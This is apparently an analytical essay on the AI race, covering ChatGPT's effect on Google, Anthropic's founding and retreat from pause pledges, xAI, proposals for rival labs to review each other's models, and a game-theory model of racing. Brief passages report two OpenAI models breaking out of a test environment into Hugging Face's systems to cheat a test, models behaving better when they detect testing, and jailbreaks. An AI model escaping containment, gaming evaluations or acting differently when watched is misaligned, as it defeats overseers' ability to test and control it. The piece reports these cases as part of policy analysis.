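Google certainly released products sooner because of ChatGPT. Its managers changed their plans within weeks, and Pichai accepts that the launch changed what was possible. According to The AI Corner's *Sundar Pichai's 10-move restructuring playbook*, he has said that people were adopting the technology faster than Google expected and that he saw this as a chance to release Google's own products. On this account, competition was only part of the reason. ChatGPT also showed that the public would put up with a chatbot that made mistakes, which Google had been afraid to test.

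It is uncertain how much sooner public chatbots arrived because of OpenAI. Pichai says that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". If so, OpenAI brought them forward by less than a year. But Pichai has an obvious interest in saying that Google was nearly ready. Google rushed out Bard almost four months after ChatGPT, and it was still not very good. Google was worried about its reputation and its search business, so it would probably have waited longer without outside pressure.

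Hassabis blames ChatGPT more openly. He told the interviewer Cleo Abram in April 2026 that it had set off a "ferocious commercial pressure race" that nobody, including OpenAI, was prepared for. He also said that every major laboratory had an equivalent system at the time and that OpenAI was simply the first to release one, according to The Times of India's *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabi on how ChatGPT ‘launch’ in November 2022*. In June he warned of a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, as Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported. Hassabis lost the first round of this race, so he has some reason to regret it. But if he is right that the systems were equivalent, ChatGPT at first changed what companies sold rather than what researchers could build.

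It is much harder to tell whether research went faster afterwards. There are good reasons to think it did, since the boom paid for enormous data centres, and Google pooled its researchers and chips and, by Brin's account, stopped underinvesting. However, Brin also believes that better algorithms have contributed more than bigger computers over the past decade, and extra money leads to bigger computers more reliably than to better algorithms. OpenAI may have had a larger effect on research before ChatGPT, when it scaled up the transformer while Google hesitated.

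Products also compete with research for resources, because chips used to answer users' questions can't be used to train a new model at the same time. Hassabis said in January 2026 that laboratories now have to "balance serving with training", according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. Before the boom, DeepMind had worked for years without pressure to contribute to Google's profits. The boom probably delayed some of the scientific work Hassabis wanted to do, even if it brought chatbots sooner.

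ChatGPT may even have led Google to work on the wrong things. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 the company was so preoccupied with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat that it neglected programming. Models that write code well have since become the basis of many other products and a tool for AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI had not neglected programming, and by the summer of 2026 Google's models were well behind theirs on programming tests.

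## Anthropic's split from OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020. Six colleagues left around the same time, and the seven founded Anthropic in 2021. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, both physicists, had helped show that language models improve predictably as they get bigger. Chris Olah had studied what happens inside neural networks, Jack Clark had worked on policy, and Amodei's sister Daniela had been another vice-president.

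In Musk's view, the split was the second way OpenAI sped up AI. Some of the people who best understood how to scale up a language model left OpenAI and started another company that could do it.

### Why they left

Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Altman and Amodei did not get on.

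Musk gave a similar but narrower account in his *Economist* interview. The News International reported that he said Anthropic's founders had lost trust in Altman's leadership, and that he described Amodei as a principled person who really worries about AI. Musk did not witness the split, since he had left OpenAI's board almost three years earlier, and his account helps his own case because he is suing Altman. He may still be right, because Sutskever and Brockman had already written in 2017 that they could not fully trust Altman's judgments.

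Amodei's statements are a little harder to reconcile. He complained that the 2019 deal with Microsoft betrayed most of OpenAI's Charter. But in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that the group had left over that deal or because they disliked selling AI. He had helped build GPT-3, the model OpenAI sold. He said they disagreed about how to do these things, and that it is more productive to leave with people you trust than to keep arguing with someone else's vision. The Microsoft deal was probably one reason the group lost trust, but not the whole disagreement.

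In December 2020 OpenAI announced, with no hint of a quarrel, that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Altman wished them well. Companies usually write politely about people who leave, so the announcement is weak evidence of why the group left but better evidence of what it planned. Anthropic has since become a large business, with revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

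### The case for a careful laboratory at the frontier

Anthropic's founders thought advanced AI might be catastrophic, but they started a company to build it because they believed somebody would develop powerful AI whatever they did. They argue that if careful people stay out, less careful people will lead the field and decide how to test the strongest models and when to release them. They also argue that a careful company near the front can look for dangers that only appear in the most capable models, and that governments are more likely to listen to it.

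Such a company might also change how its competitors behave. If it tests its models thoroughly and still makes money, customers, regulators and job applicants can ask the other companies why they don't do the same. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In October 2026, he wrote in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that it is "hugely more effective" when the company attempting it is at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange.

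In 2015, Altman argued to Musk that AI was coming anyway, so someone other than Google should build it first, and safely. Anthropic's reason for existing is close to this argument, with OpenAI in Google's place. Axios observed that the men behind the biggest AI laboratories have often presented themselves as safer and less greedy than the technology leaders before them.

Altman wanted OpenAI to be first, while Anthropic's argument only requires it to be among the leaders. In practice, these aims differ little. Calvin complained that Anthropic had responded to a White House agreement on AI by saying "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better, but the comment follows naturally from his view that influence depends on being at the frontier.

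Like Altman's argument, Anthropic's does not address when AI would arrive. Anthropic's founders did at least see that another laboratory might make dangerous AI arrive sooner, as their behaviour in 2022 shows.

The argument can also be repeated indefinitely, because anyone who loses faith in the most careful laboratory can use it to justify starting another. OpenAI's founders made it about Google, and Anthropic's founders made it about OpenAI five years later. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Each group may have been right about its predecessor, but it also added a competitor to the field.

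### Holding Claude back

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a working chatbot, Claude, and its staff of about 50 debated on Slack whether to release it. Some feared that if it succeeded, other laboratories would rush out their own chatbots with little testing. Amodei shared enough of this fear to keep Claude private, according to *Anthropic* (Singh, 2026).

Anthropic explained its decision to delay Claude's release in a March 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*. The company did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, so it used Claude for safety research first. It began to release it once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

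This sacrifice came at a bad time. The crypto exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic in April 2022, collapsed that November. Nineteen days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT and got the fame that Anthropic had passed up. When a *Time* reporter asked Amodei about the decision two years later, he said, "I suspect it was the right thing to do."

Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by a few months at most. Google was also holding its chatbots back, but that didn't matter once OpenAI decided to release ChatGPT. When several laboratories have similar systems, the least cautious one determines when the first is released. An extra laboratory can therefore bring a release forward but can't delay it by itself. This is a good reason to think that splitting one laboratory into two tends to speed things up, but it didn't in this case, because Anthropic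 waited and OpenAI would presumably have released ChatGPT even without the split.

Amodei says Anthropic still makes choices of this kind. In his reply to Calvin, he listed the delayed release of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, among the costly things the company had done for safety in the past year.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic had kept its chatbot Claude private to avoid a race, but once ChatGPT was out, this could no longer slow anyone down. Anthropic formally introduced Claude in March 2023, after Notion, Quora, DuckDuckGo and a few other partners had tested it for months. A year later, less than two years after shelving the chatbot, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it advertised as better than its competitors on most common tests.

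In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to pause, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within eight months. That is probably the best example of the race to the top working, although neither company had to give up much to publish a framework.

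In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to slow down or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change, made in the third version of the policy, as necessary for flexibility.

The usual argument for such a change is that a company pausing alone would fall behind and do little to reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, a newsletter from early 2026, described how companies that loosen their commitments on this basis develop AI faster, which gives every company a reason to loosen them further.

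Anthropic's founding argument can support either side of the dispute over whether to promise to stop even if competitors don't. If the company does good only while it is near the front, such a promise puts that good at risk. But it can hardly raise other companies' standards by promising only to match them. Amodei had been on the other side of a similar dispute in 2019, when he fought to protect the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing.

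The papers Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public suggest that it won't slow down on its own. In the blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets them to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will adopt the rest of a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does. He also found that Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the work of building better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

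The Future of Life Institute's safety index is a rough test of whether Anthropic has raised the industry's standards. In the 2026 edition, Anthropic ranked first of nine companies with a C+ and led in five of the six categories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. No company got an A in any category. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the companies were backing away from earlier promises. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, cited military work, which several companies had once broadly prohibited and now sought. Anthropic may have kept standards from falling further, but it has not stopped the retreat and has taken part in it.

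### Google's share of Anthropic

OpenAI's founders wanted a strong laboratory that Google did not own, but Google owns a substantial part of Anthropic. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports, based on the final prospectus, that when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Google held 13.4% of the company and Amazon 14.6%. Google had invested about $23 billion before the share sale and bought another $10 billion of shares alongside it. At the offer price of $83 a share, its stake was worth about $147 billion.

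Google held 14% of Anthropic in 2025 after investing a little over $3 billion, according to court documents cited in DatacenterDynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*. Google has since spent roughly $30 billion more, but its share has fallen slightly because Anthropic kept issuing new shares to other investors at much higher prices. The US Justice Department had proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies but dropped the idea.

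Google has little formal power over Anthropic because its shares in the company carry no votes. A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally chooses a majority of the directors, though Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

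Google has more influence as a supplier. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, or around $17 billion a year, even if it doesn't use everything it pays for. The total is nearly four times what Google has invested. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its cloud suppliers might put their own need for compute first and might learn things about its business that help them compete with it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also resell Claude to their cloud customers. These resales made up roughly 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

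Google has also given Anthropic a reason to hurry. In April 2026 it agreed to invest $10 billion immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Contracts that Anthropic later filed with the regulator allow Google to tie the $30 billion to revenue, Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. A revenue target would make it harder for Anthropic to delay a model, because missing the target could mean losing the investment.

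How much Anthropic's ties to Google weaken the account of OpenAI as a counterweight depends on what OpenAI was meant to prevent. In 2015, its founders mainly feared that one company would control AGI. Google doesn't control Anthropic, and its Gemini models compete with Claude for many of the same customers. But if the danger is that a few giant companies end up with the money and the chips, Anthropic adds to it, because Google profits when Anthropic does well. Musk, who leases Anthropic a computing centre, also profits when it does well.

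Google's investment in Anthropic also complicates Musk's claim that his actions accelerated AI. If Anthropic has sped up AI, it did so partly with Google's money and chips, which Google could have refused to supply.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control but "races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

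The signers include Tegmark, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, Guillaume Verdon, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI with Musk. Their objections must differ. Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, so he presumably objects more to Anthropic's lobbying than to its speed.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the organisers' three specific charges:

- **Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage.** Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports this.
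- **It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.** This is true, though the signers' claim that it weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair, since it published the new policy.
- **It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.** The evidence is mixed. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. But it had also supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

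The organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but say they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. A reader can therefore accept most of the statement and still think Anthropic is the most careful of the leading laboratories, which is roughly what the safety index found. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed".

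Anthropic's spokesperson said in Nolan's article that the company had tried to show that "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and that it remained true to its vision. This restates the founding argument without answering the charges. Amodei had already given a fuller answer in his October reply to Calvin. Besides SB 53 and the Mythos delay, he cited strict safeguards against biological weapons, a clash with the Pentagon, and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. These choices cost Anthropic money, and they are fair evidence that it is not simply using safety as advertising. He was less convincing when he treated its heavy spending on speeding up AI research as ordinary business, because the critics object to its becoming ordinary.

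Some of Anthropic's staff have lost faith in the company, as its founders once did in OpenAI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction. On the day of the share sale, he spoke outside the company's headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon chose to campaign for a slowdown, although both companies were founded on the premise that a slowdown was hopeless.

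### Without OpenAI

Anthropic in its present form could not exist without OpenAI. The seven founders worked together there and learned to train very large language models on its computers. When they looked for funding for their own company, they could point to GPT-3.

However, several of them might have done similar work elsewhere. Amodei had worked at Baidu and Google Brain before he joined OpenAI in 2016, and Olah had also come from Google Brain. Without OpenAI, they could easily have stayed at Google. They would have had far more chips there, but they would also have worked under the hesitant managers Brin later described. The public would most likely have got chatbots later. It is less clear whether the research would have gone more slowly, because Amodei and his colleagues might have persuaded Google to scale up sooner.

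They might also have left Google to start a company, as other researchers did. Aidan Gomez and Noam Shazeer both co-wrote the transformer paper. Gomez co-founded the AI company Cohere in 2019. Shazeer left in 2021, after Google would not release his chatbot, and co-founded Character.AI.

Money for a safety-minded laboratory might have been available without OpenAI too. Bankman-Fried's funding round came seven months before ChatGPT started the investment boom. He belonged to effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence to try to do the most good, and many of Anthropic's early employees came from it. Its members had concluded, independently of OpenAI, that AI was one of humanity's most neglected risks. But Anthropic's investors were backing people who had just built GPT-3 at OpenAI, and a similar group without that record would probably have raised much less.

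Musk's explanation of the split also reduces his own part in it. If Anthropic's founders left because they had lost trust in Altman, then the company exists largely because of how Altman ran OpenAI after Musk had gone. Amodei and his colleagues might have stayed under a leader they trusted instead of starting a rival company.

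## xAI, and Musk's proposal that rivals check each other's models

In 2023 Musk founded another company, xAI, to compete in the AI race. In his July 2026 interview he also proposed that the leading companies inspect each other's new models before releasing them.

### The pause letter and the founding of xAI

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. The signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's new GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused. None of the leading laboratories stopped. Musk had set up xAI earlier that month but did not announce it until 12 July.

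Musk may have had a selfish motive. xAI had no model yet, so it would have lost nothing in a pause, and Musk would have had six months to hire researchers and buy chips while OpenAI and Google waited. But he had been warning about AI for years, as Pastis recounts in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon’* (2023). He made the remark about the demon in 2014, and in 2017 he called for regulation at a meeting of American state governors. Musk probably did want a pause and was also preparing for the more likely case that nobody would agree to one. He should still have told people who read the letter that he was about to become a competitor.

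xAI's stated goal was to "understand the true nature of the universe". In April 2023 Musk had explained on Fox News why he thought such an AI would be safe: it would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of the universe. That isn't much protection, since people find many animals interesting and still keep them in cages.

He gave CNBC more practical reasons in May. He worried that Microsoft had more control over OpenAI than OpenAI's leaders realised, complained that Page was "cavalier" about AI, and objected to companies profiting from it, though he ran xAI as a business. He also called himself "a huge idiot" for leaving OpenAI before it became successful. So xAI was partly another counterweight, this time to OpenAI and Microsoft as well as Google, and partly a way to return to a field he regretted leaving.

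Musk recruited some of xAI's first staff from DeepMind and Microsoft, much as OpenAI had recruited from Google. xAI also named Dan Hendrycks as an adviser. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which three years later published the statement calling Anthropic unsafe.

### Grok and the move into SpaceX

xAI released Grok later in 2023. The chatbot has at times made racist remarks and called itself a version of Hitler, according to Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*. That is a poor record for a founder who had warned so often about careless AI companies.

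Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Musk led a group of investors that tried unsuccessfully to buy OpenAI for $97.4 billion in 2025. SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026 and later renamed it SpaceXAI. By October the company was using another name, SpaceX Super Intelligence, in announcements such as *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (SpaceXSI, 2026).

SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June 2026, and AI was central to what it told investors. The Economist reported that its value rose to $2.6 trillion within days but had fallen to $1.6 trillion by late July, a fifth below where the shares began trading. Soon after the listing, SpaceX announced that it was buying Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, for $60 billion. In early July the two companies were about to release their first joint model, meant to compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Constantin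 (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*.

All 11 of Musk's co-founders had left xAI by May, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’*. *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Calls xAI a ‘Failure’* (Dellinger, 2026) relays a report that Musk forced out the last of them, Ross Nordeen, who abruptly lost access to the company's systems and group chat.

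LeCun, who has left Meta and started his own AI project, told CNBC in June that xAI was "kind of a failure, frankly". He thought Musk would struggle to hire top researchers because he had treated his team so badly, and was renting out data centres because he had no other way to recover their cost. Hoffman made a similar complaint that month, calling SpaceX a "premium-priced CoreWeave", after a company that rents out computing power. He saw the purchase of Cursor as evidence that SpaceX could not build good AI itself.

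Neither man is neutral, since LeCun has quarrelled with Musk in public for years and Hoffman has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. But anyone can check that the founders left and that SpaceX rents out its computers, and Musk has conceded much of the rest. He had once called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil". In July he admitted that he had been "clearly wrong" about the company and predicted that it would "undoubtedly" have a successor to its best model ready soon, Zimmermann reported. In October he announced that one of his own products, Grok Bot, would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*).

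SpaceXAI released a new flagship model, Grok 4.5, in July, so "failure" is too strong a word for it. But its position as a counterweight is odd, because it rents a computing centre to Anthropic, which Musk considers the leader, and offers Anthropic's model to its own customers. If xAI has sped up AI, it may have done so mainly by building data centres quickly and leasing one to Anthropic.

### Musk's reason for wanting to be first

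In August 2026, at his first meeting with all of Cursor's staff, Musk said that AI would inevitably become impossible for people to control, and that SpaceX's AI division therefore had to build it before other companies did. Landymore, who cites The Information for this account, thinks the argument makes no sense, because it shouldn't matter who builds the technology first if nobody will be able to control it.

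One possible answer is that the first company to build such an AI might be able to shape its goals before losing the ability to intervene, much as parents influence children who later leave home. Musk may have had something like this in mind, since he said in October that people who build the models may be able to correct their course. But any laboratory can use this argument, and the same is true of the argument behind Anthropic's founding.

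It is also an argument for winning the race, like the one in Altman's first email to Musk in 2015. Musk made his argument only a month after suggesting that all the leading laboratories should cooperate.

### How mutual review would work

Quiroz-Gutierrez and The Economist describe the main steps of Musk's proposal:

1. The leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security.
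2. Before a company releases a new model, its competitors get a week or two to examine it.
3. A competitor that finds a danger flags it, and the company fixes it. The government steps in only if the company is not dealing with the problem.
4. Chinese laboratories take part too, and reviewers can flag risks to both Washington and Beijing.

Musk wanted the checks to start immediately and thought even six months was a long time, given how quickly the models were improving. He accepted that he might have to talk to Altman, and said they could set aside their differences "for the good of the world".

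Musk wanted competitors to do the checking because he doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could tell whether a model was safe to release. The best argument for his proposal is that people at another frontier lab know how such models work and what tends to go wrong with them, and also have a motive to look hard for faults. He was referring to that motive when he said that "competitors can keep each other honest".

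However, the proposal leaves the hardest decisions to officials. Suppose Google's engineers think one of OpenAI's models is dangerous, and OpenAI says it has fixed the problem. An official then has to decide which group of experts is right, although Musk's reason for involving competitors was that officials can't judge such things.

### Hassabis's proposal and the Frontier Model Forum

Musk was building on a plan that Hassabis had published on 14 July, six days before the interview. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a federal regulator's supervision.

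The companies already have the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They voluntarily tell each other about vulnerabilities and threats but don't share unreleased models. xAI was not a member when Musk made his proposal.

| | Musk's proposal | Hassabis's proposal | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines a new model | Competing laboratories | The standards body, with government agencies and outside auditors | Nobody, as members share only information |
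| Time before release | One or two weeks | Up to 30 days | None |
| Power to stop a release | Governments, if the company ignores a problem | None at first, but later a model would have to pass before its US release | None |
| Chinese laboratories | Included | Could be included if their models are advanced enough | No Chinese members |

Hassabis would define a frontier model by its scores on a set of tests and exempt models that score lower, including most from start-ups and universities. The new body would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safety rules. It would update the tests perhaps every three months. Eventually it would write its own tests and keep them secret from the laboratories, which could otherwise train their models to do well on them.

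Hassabis proposed an AI watchdog funded mostly by the industry but with a majority of independent experts on its board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Amodei preferred a government agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block unsafe models.

Hassabis's body could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if the danger became serious enough, but Musk's proposal includes no way to do this. His reviewers might delay a faulty model by a few weeks, but the companies would keep training its successors as fast as before. The proposal might make the race safer, but it would do little about the acceleration he says he helped to cause.

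### What a competitor could find in two weeks

Two weeks is enough time for some useful checks. A frontier lab already has automated tests for hacking skill and dangerous biological knowledge, and it could run them on a competitor's model within days. Soon after they gain access, skilled testers often find jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

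Other faults take longer to find. A model may behave well in a short conversation but badly during a task that lasts several days. It may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Reviewers from a rival company would have to look for these problems using unfamiliar software, while also doing their regular jobs. Hassabis proposed allowing up to 30 days for checks by a body whose staff would do nothing else.

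Amodei has since suggested a much longer wait for a related purpose. A laboratory would have to wait 60 to 90 days, and perhaps much longer in future, after training a model before using it to develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the idea but would also require the company to release the model to the public for at least 90 days first. Far more people could then look for faults than in any group of reviewers, but the public would also be exposed to those faults.

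A check shortly before release may come too late. In the week of Musk's interview, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked their way out of an isolated testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They did it to cheat on an internal test. Companies run tests like this during development, before competitors would see the model.

Companies also keep some powerful models for their own use. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that staff at the two companies fear some of these models are too dangerous ever to release. Under Musk's proposal, nobody outside the company would examine a model that its developer never planned to release.

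### Trade secrets and competition law

A company can benefit greatly from a model that no other company has. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming tool Codex, wrote in September 2026 that the model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it was not generally available. Sottiaux said it had made the staff so productive that they would ship some products about six months early. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces the message.

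Reviewers from another company would share in that advantage. They could use the model for their own work, or save its answers and train their own model to imitate them. OpenAI could limit this by letting them run only agreed tests on computers it controlled, but the reviewers would then find fewer faults.

The companies are already nervous about sharing information with outside evaluators, who don't sell a competing model. Anthropic and OpenAI tried to get significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried that the findings might reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Musk should understand the concern, since xAI has accused OpenAI of hiring xAI engineers to obtain secrets. Ten days before he proposed that the companies share models, he was calling Altman a scammer on social media.

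Including Chinese companies would be even harder. In June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's best models, Mythos and Fable, so it was very unlikely to let Anthropic send an unreleased successor to a laboratory in Beijing. Musk was still right to want Chinese companies involved. By July some of their models were close to the best American ones, and several of these companies let anyone download their models. A company can't take back a model that people have downloaded, so it is especially important to find its faults before release.

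The calls could also cause trouble under competition law. American companies may agree on safety standards, as many industries do, but the law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. People who regularly discuss their unreleased products could easily start coordinating release dates or prices. An agreement to hold back a model for safety reasons would also keep a product from customers, so the companies would need good evidence that the danger was real. SpaceXAI would have particular reason to be careful because it has a competition lawsuit against OpenAI.

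Smaller companies might suffer as well. In September the White House had an unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), large companies had seen it, but open-source developers had largely been unable to. Musk's group could create the same problem if its members decided who counted as a leading company. Hassabis's plan is better on this point, because any organisation could qualify by reaching the published scores, and the government would oversee the body.

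### The temptation to delay a rival

Under mutual review, a company could gain by exaggerating a fault in a competitor's model, and it could defend a false alarm as caution. Even a short delay matters when rivals release models so close together. In July, SpaceXAI announced Grok 4.5 one day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol.

An episode in June shows how much one warning can harm a developer. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly alerted the US government to a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5. The government then ordered a suspension on 11 June, and Anthropic had to take both Fable and Mythos off the market and spend two and a half weeks negotiating their return. Lichtenberg writes that many cybersecurity experts thought the response was disproportionate and badly designed.

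Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so Jassy had little reason to want the company to suffer. The head of a company with no stake in Anthropic might have been less scrupulous. But Anthropic was already working on the flaw, and under Musk's proposed rule the government would not have intervened. The episode gives some support to Musk's view that officials should wait, but it also shows why a competitor might want to call them.

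Reviewers might also underreport problems. SpaceXAI earns more than a billion dollars a month from Anthropic, and Google owns a large part of Anthropic. Neither would benefit from a warning that stopped Anthropic selling its best model. Even companies without such ties might review each other leniently because their own models would be reviewed next. One remedy would be to make reviewers submit evidence that an independent expert could reproduce, and to penalise companies that repeatedly raised false alarms. That would require an organisation much like the one Hassabis proposed.

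### What had happened by December 2026

Hassabis's plan was popular from the start, and The Information listed Altman and Nadella among those who praised it in July. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the group, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had first wanted the federal government to supervise it, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*,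 adds that the body would certify outside auditors and set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents. Nobody had yet explained how it would enforce its rules.

The planned authority is closer to Hassabis's proposal than to Musk's, because it relies on auditors instead of competitors. But it lacks the government supervision Hassabis wanted, so companies can ignore it more easily. The three companies do not appear to have launched it by early December.

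OpenAI and Anthropic have been less consistent about letting outsiders test their models. In September, OpenAI promised to let outside groups assess models during training, which would help with dangers that appear before release, but it named no partners and set no terms for access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Three days after that report, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) said that both companies reportedly planned to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

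There is no public sign that competing laboratories have begun giving each other early access to their models, or that Musk has arranged the regular calls he wanted to start immediately. SpaceXAI also does not appear to have joined the Frontier Model Forum, although membership would require much less of it than Musk asked of other laboratories.

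## Did founding OpenAI speed AI up?

Musk did not say whether AI arrived earlier because of OpenAI or has improved faster each year since. There is fairly good evidence that it arrived earlier, at least for chatbots. The evidence for a faster pace is weak, because training compute grew at about the same rate before and after 2015, and the best-documented recent speed-up probably comes mostly from AI that helps with research.

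### A race with one winner

Two years before OpenAI was founded, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examined how competition affects the chance of a disaster by modelling AI development as a race that only one team can win.

Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster.

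A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, so skill matters more when µ is larger. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, which rarely changes the result when µ is 10 but often does when µ is 1.

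A team that cuts its precautions a little is slightly more likely to win. But if it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely for nothing. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the point where these effects balance and no team can do better by changing only its own choice, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. If there are *n* teams and each knows only its own capability, the answer is:

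*s* = *c* / (*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1

Suppose µ is 2 and enmity is 0.5. With two teams, the denominator is 1.5, so a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6. With five teams, the denominator is 3, and the same team chooses 0.3 because it has four rivals to beat instead of one. Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the risk of disaster rises from 19% to 44%.

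### When another team adds to the danger

The model's formulas give these risks of disaster at an enmity of 0.5:

| Teams | µ = 2, each knows only its own capability | µ = 2, all know everyone's | µ = 4, each knows only its own capability | µ = 4, all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 23% | 5% | 12% |
| 3 | 25% | 32% | 3% | 17% |
| 5 | 44% | 45% | 4% | 27% |
| 7 | 56% | 55% | 13% | 34% |

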